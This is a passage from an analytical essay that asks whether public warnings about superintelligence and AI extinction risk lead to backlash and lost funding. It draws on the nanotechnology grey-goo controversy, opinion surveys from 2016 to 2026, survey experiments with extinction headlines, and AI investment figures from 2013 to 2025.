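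Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to the dispute over superintelligence, because scientists who wanted government money tried to separate their field from a speculative catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) Eric Drexler, then at MIT's AI laboratory, imagined "assemblers", machines too small to see that could build almost anything by positioning molecules, precisely and without pollution. Some might copy themselves, and Drexler warned that escaped copies could consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". He named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to life on Earth.

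Fear of nanotechnology spread widely after April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy thought that self-replicating machines and intelligent robots might destroy humanity, and that people should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. In 2003, according to *Physics World*, the Prince of Wales's concern about nanotechnology led to banner headlines about grey goo. The science writer Roger Highfield found it depressing that the future king had listened to someone who seemed to oppose scientific developments by reflex.

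Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize, was a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler, Rudy Baum (2003) explained that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support. Smalley had said that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the field, and that the national programme should go ahead. This is almost the full backlash argument, and Smalley had a direct interest in the funding.

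Smalley also had a scientific objection, which supplied the argument's last premise, that the danger is not real. He and Drexler debated it, and neither persuaded the other. Smalley wrote that an assembler would need "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. He added that a machine using something like an enzyme instead would need water inside it and could not make steel or silicon. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He thought a machine could control a reaction by holding whole molecules in the right positions, and said his designs were for desktop factories with computers and conveyors, not swarms of roaming robots.

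Smalley also thought that warnings would turn people against the field. Drexler expected false reassurance to do so, as Russell later did for AI. He wrote that Smalley's attempt to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose other scientists to a destructive backlash. Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to disarmament.

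Smalley's evidence of public fear came from a school district near Houston, where he had recently given a talk. Hundreds of pupils had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he found most of those pupils deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler. But the pupils had written about their enthusiasm for nanotechnology, so at least in this small and unusual group, fear had not ended interest in it.

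Legislators were considering funding for nanotechnology at the same time. According to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, the House of Representatives passed a bill in May by 405 votes to 19. In April, the political scientist Langdon Winner had told the House Science Committee that efforts to ignore public concerns about research had bred distrust and resistance, and he had proposed citizen panels to study the issues.

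The House bill, U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), would have ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his proposal, was feasible. Reviewers would have identified the main technical barriers. If they thought it possible, they would also have estimated when it might arrive and recommended a research agenda. The final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. The New Atlantis, in an account sympathetic to Drexler, pointed out that chemists had already achieved this. It also reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

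This is clearer evidence of a field's representatives shaping an official document than anything in the British or American AI reports of 2016 to 2018. However, the lobbyists did not persuade Congress to avoid frightening subjects. The same law ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also required the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", thirteen years before the White House discussed superintelligence. It included citizens' panels among the ways to consult the public.

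Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, with the annual sum rising from about $810 million in 2005 to just over $1 billion in 2008. Its members had clearly heard about Joy's essay, published three years before the law, and about the fears of grey goo that newspapers were covering widely. The law suggests that talk of catastrophe does not reliably make legislators less willing to fund a technology.

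Drexler's vision may have helped to raise the money. The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were investing in a technology that would transform the world, and would not have spent billions on stain-resistant trousers. One congressman spoke in the debate of a coming "age of self-replication". A few speeches do not prove why hundreds of members voted for the bill. But if the magazine was right, the industry wanted to keep the money that Drexler's vision had attracted while rejecting the fears it had also raised.

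Funding continued to grow after the alarm. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* put President Bush's request for 2006 at over $1 billion, compared with the $464 million the programme received in 2001. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* reported a record request of $2.2 billion and a total of more than $45 billion since 2001. The request for 2026 was much lower, at $1.45 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). That drop came more than twenty years after the grey-goo headlines, under a different administration, so the headlines are very unlikely to have caused it.

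In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) believed the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, while some wanted more research into whether tiny particles could harm people's health.

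The academies' final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It explained why the academies thought such a catastrophe unlikely, then concentrated on the nearer danger of nanoparticles. It called for public debate, immediate research into the particles' effects, and rules to limit people's exposure to them. Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the critics. The report suggests that a sceptical committee can discuss a frightening subject openly without endorsing the fear.

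Drexler's own branch of the field did less well. In 2004 he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Two years later the National Research Council's reviewers examined his proposal, even though Congress had removed it from their task, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the machines he proposed could do. They suggested experiments, but the federal programme continued to spend mainly on materials, electronics and medicine. The dispute left the field as a whole with more money, but it isolated Drexler, who had warned about it. If AI followed the same course, research on superintelligence and how to control it would be more likely to lose support than AI research in general.

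### Drawing conclusions from four chosen cases

Gene-splicing and nanotechnology both grew after prominent talk of catastrophe, which refutes the strong version of the backlash argument, that such talk always causes a field to lose its funding. But the four cases can't be used to estimate how often a backlash happens, because people remember these technologies for being controversial. Nobody in the debate over AI has compiled a list of all the technologies whose developers warned of disaster, with a matching list of those whose developers did not.

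Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because scientists do not choose at random when to speak openly. The biologists of 1974 may have spoken openly because they expected to find workable precautions. If so, the precautions may have contributed more to the good outcome than the openness did. Companies may be most tempted to offer reassurance when a technology is dangerous, which would make reassurance look more harmful than it is.

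AI also differs from each of the four technologies in ways that could change the outcome. Gene-splicing depended heavily on a few public funders, which could enforce a pause by threatening to withhold grants. Companies pay for much of the work on AI and could ignore such a threat. A hostile legislature would therefore have to restrict AI by law, because cutting public funding would not be enough.

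British shoppers who disliked modified soya could easily buy something else, so supermarkets had little reason to defend it. People who rely on a search engine or a translation program would lose something by giving it up. They might also see no connection between that program and a superintelligent machine that does not yet exist, whereas opponents of modified food objected to a product already on sale.

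Nuclear engineers knew what a meltdown was and could estimate its effects. *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe from AI are less clear. It also notes a critic's objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control and clear physical limits, and avoids it by comparing AI with civil power stations. Some of the difference remains, because a government can count and inspect its reactors, while anyone with a copy of an AI program can run it on ordinary hardware.

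Nanotechnology resembles AI most in how its scientists behaved, but it may be a poor guide to how the public will react. In 2003 nobody was close to building an assembler and hardly anyone was trying. Public fear of assemblers faded when none appeared, much as the fear of automation had in the late 1960s. Several large companies, by contrast, are openly trying to build general AI, and each more capable system gives people a new reason to take the warnings seriously.

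## Surveys and experiments on fear, trust and support for AI

The histories of other technologies can only suggest how people might react to warnings about AI. Pollsters have asked people directly, and researchers have run experiments in which some participants read about extinction and others did not. The polls and experiments bear mainly on the second and third steps of the backlash argument, that warnings make people afraid of AI and that this fear becomes hostility towards the whole field.

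Commentators often confuse four attitudes. People may be worried about AI, distrust the organisations that build it, want the government to regulate it, or want the government to stop funding research. Someone can hold any one of these attitudes without the others. Because worry alone does not hold research back, the backlash argument requires that people want the government to stop funding it, or at least want rules strict enough to impede it.

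### British opinion in 2016

In March 2016, the British Science Association released a poll on robots and AI. Neither House of Parliament had yet taken evidence on the subject, and the Commons committee's first hearing on robotics was two months away. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 36 per cent of the public believed that the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 per cent expected it to lead to fewer jobs within ten years.

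A survey from the same winter asked what people wanted the government to do. For Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which the Royal Society commissioned, interviewers visited 978 people aged 15 and over between 22 January and 8 February 2016. Only 9 per cent had heard of the term "machine learning", so the interviewers read out a definition. They then offered four views of the government's role:

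- 37 per cent wanted private companies to develop machine learning without public funding but under rules;
- 34 per cent wanted the government to fund further research;
- 12 per cent wanted neither public funding nor rules;
- 8 per cent wanted the government to act against machine learning, for example with laws to discourage research.

Most of the rest did not know. The 8 per cent is a small share, and it is the most direct measure of opposition to research from the years of the warnings. The two polls had different samples and questions, so they can be compared only roughly. But even if everyone who wanted laws against research also feared for humanity's survival, more than three-quarters of those with that fear did not want such laws.

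Support for public funding looks low compared with the 79 per cent who, in an earlier survey, thought the government should fund scientific research in general. Ipsos MORI thought this might reflect lower support for a government role in machine learning, but the question also had no answer for people who wanted both public money and strict rules. The 49 per cent who rejected public funding still wanted companies to continue the work, which does not suggest hostility to it.

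Opinion depended heavily on what the technology was for. For facial recognition that helps to catch criminals, 61 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 15 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The figures were 22 and 48 per cent for military robots that make their own decisions, and 27 and 45 per cent for driverless vehicles. For machine learning as a whole, 29 per cent thought the benefits were greater, 29 per cent thought the risks were greater, and 36 per cent thought they were equal.

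The survey also gives a little evidence on the influence of Hollywood, which many AI researchers blamed for public fear when they wrote to the Lords committee. Among people who had heard of at least one use of machine learning, 75 per cent had heard about it from newspapers, television and other mainstream media, and 21 per cent from entertainment, including science fiction. But people may not remember where they got an idea, and the survey, part of a Royal Society project that covered only the next five to ten years, had no questions about superintelligence.

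### British fears of powerful machines

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted their answers to represent the British population. They showed respondents who had heard of AI eight short statements about its future, including that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those who saw this statement, 44 per cent had come across the idea before, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

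Fear of powerful computers was common too, but it was not the strongest fear. Fifty-one per cent were concerned that people would rely too much on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships, and the same share were concerned that people would come to prefer AI to human company. The statement about powerful computers did not mention extinction or even hostility, so some of the people it worried may have been thinking of surveillance or dependence on software.

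When Cave and colleagues asked how people would describe AI to a friend, 7.7 per cent expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of computers becoming more powerful than humans (39 per cent, against 47 per cent of the better-off). This surprised the researchers, because tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with pictures from the *Terminator* films. The finding counts slightly against the idea that tabloids created the fear, but the researchers did not ask which newspapers people read.

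Almost 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said companies would go ahead whatever individuals thought, and others said politicians never listened. If they are right, the fourth step of the backlash argument is in doubt, because public hostility can reduce funding only if voters or customers can act on it.

In their introduction, Cave and colleagues also repeated both versions of the warning, that exaggerated expectations could undermine research and investment, and that exaggerated fears could keep people from adopting useful systems such as better medical diagnosis. But they did not ask about funding or whether anyone would refuse a product, so their results cannot confirm either claim.

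### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had organised the AAAI's panel on long-term futures, examined three decades of *The New York Times*. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, despite researchers' complaints of alarmist journalism. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs had grown in recent years, as had hopes for healthcare and education.

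The complaint was right about the direction of one kind of story but wrong about the overall balance, at least in this newspaper. A serious American daily is a poor guide to British tabloids or social media, and its readers may have remembered one frightening article better than many optimistic ones. Its coverage is also only indirect evidence of what the public believed. Still, anyone who claimed in 2016 that the press presented AI mainly as a menace needed evidence from another source.

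### American opinion in 2018

The most detailed survey of the period is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2019. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for it between 6 and 14 June 2018. Forty-one per cent supported the development of AI, 22 per cent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

Before the question, each person read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, which probably raised support. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives part of the list, including translating languages and predicting who is at risk of disease. A list of weapons might have produced less support.

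Zhang and Dafoe then asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is close to general AI as defined earlier and well short of superintelligence. Support was lower, with 31 per cent in favour and 27 per cent against. In the long run, 34 per cent of respondents expected the technology to be harmful for humanity and about 26 per cent expected it to be good. Those expecting harm included 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an option worded to include possible human extinction.

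People who expected worse outcomes from high-level machine intelligence tended to be less supportive of developing it. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those who were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence also tended to be less supportive of AI in general, with a correlation of 0.61, which is roughly what the third step of the backlash argument predicts.

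These correlations are the best evidence for the argument in the surveys of the time, but they do not show that fear came first. A person who distrusts new technology, or whose job looks easy to automate, may give gloomy answers to all three questions. More people also supported building general AI than opposed it, even though a third of the public expected it to cause harm. Supporters of AI as a whole outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one.

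AI researchers were only slightly more optimistic than the public. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same study, compares the two groups' average expectations on a scale from −2 to 2. The public averaged −0.17 and experts in an earlier survey averaged 0.08, both close to neutral. The experts gave an average probability of 9 per cent to an extremely bad outcome.

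Eighty-two per cent of Americans also agreed that AI, robots or both required careful management. A majority that large must include at least half of those who supported developing AI, so wanting safeguards evidently does not mean wanting the field to stop.

Trust varied by organisation. About half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military to develop AI, compared with 44 per cent for technology companies. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. Asked about managing the technology, 41 per cent trusted technology companies and only 26 per cent trusted the federal government. This distrust has more to do with the record of particular institutions than with superintelligence, so officials would not have improved Facebook's reputation by avoiding the word.

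The median survey respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Most of the official documents of 2016 to 2018 had called general AI decades away or not in sight, and had said little more about it. They had not persuaded the public that it was distant, so people were already forming expectations about it without much help from official advice.

When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about fifteen global risks over the next ten years, respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe. Among problems that AI might cause, they were most concerned about surveillance, cyberattacks, fake content online and data privacy. They rated a failure of critical systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity as less likely than most of the other problems.

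### Opinion in 2026

American opinion is now much more negative. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

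*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, also reports what people wanted from the government. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting technological innovation. The public's wish for a slower pace is therefore not a general rejection of new technology.

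In November, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data to see how much the answers depended on the question. In a Pew Research Center poll, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle option. Offering a middle option reduced the share of positive answers, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Pew asked about concern and excitement in general, so its result cannot show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2018.

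In other polls, answers varied with the question and the respondent's party, so a single figure for "public opinion on AI" is misleading. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and 48.6 per cent called AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 per cent said the same of the risk to the average American. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), many people expected large benefits despite their worries, and 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

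Support for regulation is strong. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation, like the rules for medicines. A majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits and chose the questions, so its figures need more caution than AP-NORC's, but the two polls point the same way. Under the rules for medicines, companies can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it, yet governments still fund a great deal of medical research.

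Distrust of politicians makes this opinion harder to turn into law. Labow reported that 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and that 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it.

Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, described a study by the pollster Gallup, which found that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future. These national averages don't show whether the frequent users are the fearful ones. But this level of fear has not stopped large numbers of people from using AI products, although hostility to AI was expected to include refusing them.

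The 2026 polls support the backlash argument better than the 2016 and 2018 polls did. Most Americans are now worried about AI, most want it to develop more slowly, and many would accept restrictions on the most advanced systems. These views are much milder than wanting the government to stop funding research. They also harm society only if the argument's fifth premise is true and the danger is too small to justify the restrictions, which cannot be determined from polls.

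### Experiments with frightening messages

Researchers can use experiments to test whether warnings about extinction change people's minds, which they cannot do with polls. They randomly divide people into groups and give each group something different to read. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a later difference in their answers probably comes from what they read.

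Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 people. They were testing a claim some witnesses had made to the Lords committee, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

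One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

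The warnings made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the changes were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

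Reading extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The second experiment came closest to showing that the headlines distract from immediate harms, as readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. That experiment had no British participants, so it does not rule out a small effect in Britain.

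In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Lost jobs, misinformation and bias remained the main concerns even among people who had read five headlines about the end of humanity.

This result is good evidence that ordinary readers who hear about extinction don't stop caring about biased software, but it is much weaker evidence about how committees behave. A person can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, while a committee that spends a session on superintelligence has one fewer for other topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

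Hoes and Gilardi's study also tests a different claim from the backlash argument. They confirmed part of the argument's second step, that warnings increase the sense of danger, but the results they discuss do not include trust in researchers or support for public spending. In the earlier experiments, they measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not give those results.

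Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on military spending. All participants read that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an arms race in AI. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would cause a catastrophic war. The third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people and not to destroy civilisation. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

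The article with Musk's warning slightly reduced support for military investment. Hawking's appeal and the nationalist article had no detectable effect on either answer. The results fit the backlash argument only in part, since only one frightening message lowered support, and only for one kind of spending. Musk's warning also described how the spending itself could cause the disaster. Someone who turns against an arms race for that reason may still support research on medical software or AI safety.

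In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and see nothing in the warnings that concerns them personally. They say that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more, based on a test of both kinds of message with 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public involvement, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

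If these findings are right, AI researchers who feared a backlash avoided the wrong subject. Lost jobs and biased decisions would provoke more opposition than a chapter on superintelligence, and official advice from 2016 onwards discussed both problems at length.

### One message and years of coverage

An experiment with a few headlines measures how people answer shortly after reading them. Years of coverage could have a larger effect, because people hear the same warning from friends, politicians and company executives and may come to treat it as common knowledge. The effect could also be smaller, because people get used to a warning they hear every week and because others argue against it. Multiplying 0.28 points by the number of articles published since 2014 would therefore not give the total effect.

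The 2024 participants were also already familiar with the subject. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a widely reported statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so an experiment a year later could measure only the effect of a reminder. People already frightened by earlier coverage were as likely to be in the control group as in any other group, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

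Coverage can also have effects through people who never read it. If a newspaper campaign persuades one minister to restrict research, the field may lose funding even though average opinion stays the same. British supermarkets' withdrawal of genetically modified food may have been an example. Survey experiments do not reproduce such decisions.

Repeated polls can track opinion over years but cannot show why it changed. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a repeated survey of American adults, found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021, and that support for slowing down advanced AI was widespread. ChatGPT came out between those dates. People could try a capable system themselves, read about its mistakes and wonder about their jobs, while warnings of extinction became more prominent.

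The warnings may even have resulted partly from the same change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of existential risk caused hype and investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the interest and money, and that the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. On that account, fear and funding rise together because both follow progress in AI. A poll taken before and after ChatGPT's release could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product, because the public encountered both at nearly the same time.

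## Funding figures: what happened after the warnings

Both versions of the warning end in a loss of funding, and checking whether one occurred requires investment figures rather than opinion polls. Investors put much more money into AI after each of the two periods of public alarm about superintelligence than they had before it, and no general AI winter has followed. Alarm may still have reduced funding, but if it did, other causes more than made up the loss.

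### What the figures count

The longest yearly series is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It starts in 2013 and tracks "corporate investment", the sum of four kinds of deal: private investment such as venture capital, purchases of minority stakes, mergers and acquisitions, and public share offerings. The price of an acquisition goes to the company's former owners, so it shows confidence in AI but does not pay for research.

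The total also includes companies that few people would think of as AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars, as the largest private AI investment of 2022, and a stake in a Colombian insurance and investment group as one of the largest minority stakes. The firm that supplies the data keeps adding companies, which raises the totals for past years. The figure for investment in 2021 rose from $276 billion in the 2023 edition to $361 billion in the 2026 edition. Comparisons across years should therefore use a single edition.

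Stanford HAI counts US federal grants and contracts from the point at which AI first appears in a project's records. By that measure, the government spent about $0.12 billion in 2015. Federal officials at the time used a broader definition and reported $1.1 billion for unclassified research in AI-related technologies. Stanford HAI's series is more useful for its trend than for its level.

Both series are in billions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation:

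| Year | Global corporate investment | Change on previous year | US public grants and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | 0.08 |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | 0.13 |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | 0.12 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | 0.14 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | 0.27 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 0.49 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 0.81 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 2.44 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 4.00 |
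| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 4.87 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 5.85 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | no figure |

The funding figures leave out much of the money that paid for AI research. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that the private part of its series excludes publicly traded companies and what companies spend on their own research and equipment. The budgets of Google and Facebook, which ran two of the leading laboratories of the 2010s, therefore do not appear. A second series, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins in 2015 and has a similar gap. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) warns that a single large acquisition or a change in interest rates can move a year's figure even if nothing has changed in AI.

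NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, has published its own count since the 2020 budget. Its *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists a request of $1.5 billion for 2021, excluding defence. NITRD cautioned that its figures were comparable only with others it reports, and even those can change considerably. It first reported about $3.0 billion in enacted budgets for 2024, but its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives $3.9 billion in actual spending, including unclassified work at DARPA and other military agencies. None of these totals include classified work. Federal News Network reported in 2019 that military spending on AI was approaching $1 billion, but that the Pentagon kept its overall figure classified.

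Britain has no comparable yearly series. In April 2018, the month of the Lords report, ministers announced an AI "sector deal" worth up to £950 million, which included money from industry and universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, later described a £1 billion portfolio in *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. UKRI says it has since committed a record £1.6 billion over four years, which, according to its strategy, is only part of what it will spend on AI. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they show that British public funding grew but not how fast.

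### The alarm of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, Hawking and Musk gave their best-known warnings later that year, and the open letter on AI's effects followed in January 2015. Global corporate investment in AI rose 76 per cent, from $33.6 billion in 2013 and 2014 combined to $59.3 billion in 2015 and 2016 combined.

The growth rates are more informative than the totals, because investment was already rising. It grew by 31 per cent in 2014, 34 per cent in 2015 and 33 per cent in 2016, then by 59 per cent in 2017. Frightened investors, or those who expected governments to restrict the technology, would probably have slowed down in at least one of those years.

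US public funding for AI was neither cut nor sharply increased. Stanford HAI counted $0.21 billion in the first two years and $0.26 billion in the next two. The broader official count rose from $1.1 billion in 2015 to a preliminary $1.2 billion in 2016.

This evidence suggests that the alarm was harmless, but it can't prove it. The series begins in 2013, so it gives only one growth rate from before 2015, and Bostrom's book came out halfway through that year, 2014. Deep learning was also starting to work, which could have hidden a loss. If fear kept away a tenth of the money in 2015, investment without that fear would have reached about $28 billion, a rise of 48 per cent. That rate is high but possible, since investment grew faster in 2017. A loss of half is much harder to believe, because it would mean that investment would have grown by 167 per cent in 2015 without the alarm, more than in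 any year since.

### The extinction statement of 2023

The statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority came out in May 2023. Corporate investment rose from $614 billion in the two years before 2023 to $835 billion in the two years after it, an increase of 36 per cent, or about a fifth after adjusting for US inflation. Over the same periods, private investment alone, which is closer to what AI companies can spend on research, rose from $258 billion to $496 billion.

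The choice of years matters much more here than it did for 2014. Investment fell by 30 per cent in 2022 and by another 21 per cent in 2023, the year of the statement. Looking only at 2023 could make the statement seem responsible for a fall that had begun more than a year earlier, when interest rates were rising and investors were retreating from young companies of every kind. Ray Perrault, who helped direct the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum that overall investment in start-ups had dropped in 2022, and that the team had not established whether AI start-ups did better or worse than the rest. If 2023 replaces 2021 as a pre-statement year, the increase becomes 84 per cent.

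The fall in investment in 2022 and 2023 is the nearest thing to an AI winter in the series. Corporate investment fell by 44 per cent from its 2021 peak, with acquisitions down by more than half and private investment down by 28 per cent. Stanford HAI reported at the time that the number of newly funded AI companies dropped from 1,669 to 1,392 in 2022. But this was not an AI winter, because American public grants and contracts doubled between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT brought the field more public attention than it had ever had.

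ChatGPT is also a better explanation for the recovery than the statement. OpenAI released it six months before the statement, and by 2025 companies that make generative AI, which produces text, images or code, attracted $171 billion, nearly half of all private investment in AI. Nobody can observe how much investors would have spent if the scientists and executives had never signed the statement, but the comparison rules out a loss large enough to stop the biggest boom in the field's history.

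Federal money for AI research continued to rise after the statement, to an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025. For 2026 the White House requested only $2.8 billion, a third less. The request for all federal computing research also fell by a third, from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion, so AI did no worse than the rest, although the cut looks like the kind that the warning predicted. NITRD attributes the reductions partly to a government-wide search for savings and partly to agencies usually spending more than they request on high-priority subjects. Congress decides what agencies receive, so the final budget may differ from the request.

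### Money that the alarm brought in

Some of the new money came from people worried about AI. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe, and that July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. The grants equalled only about 0.03 per cent of that year's corporate investment in AI.

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. Donors gave only about $130 million, according to OpenAI, so the pledges overstate how much money was raised out of fear of AI. But in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which started the AI boom.

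Former OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Its $580 million funding round in 2022 was the third-largest private AI investment in the United States that year. Most of it came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also giving large sums to reduce the risks of AI. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round and Anthropic raised $13 billion in another, together equal to about 15 per cent of the world's private investment in AI.

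The investors of 2025 wanted profits, and most would presumably have funded other AI companies if OpenAI and Anthropic had not existed, so it would be wrong to credit fear with the whole $53 billion. But fear led people to found two of the companies that raised the most money, an effect missing from the backlash argument. The money also sped up the research that worries people concerned about superintelligence, so they may not find this reassuring.

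Governments added smaller sums. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to a task force on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November.

### Whether sober advice prevented a winter

A defender of the warning could reply that it prevented the winter, because officials kept their advice sober and expectations and fears stayed under control.

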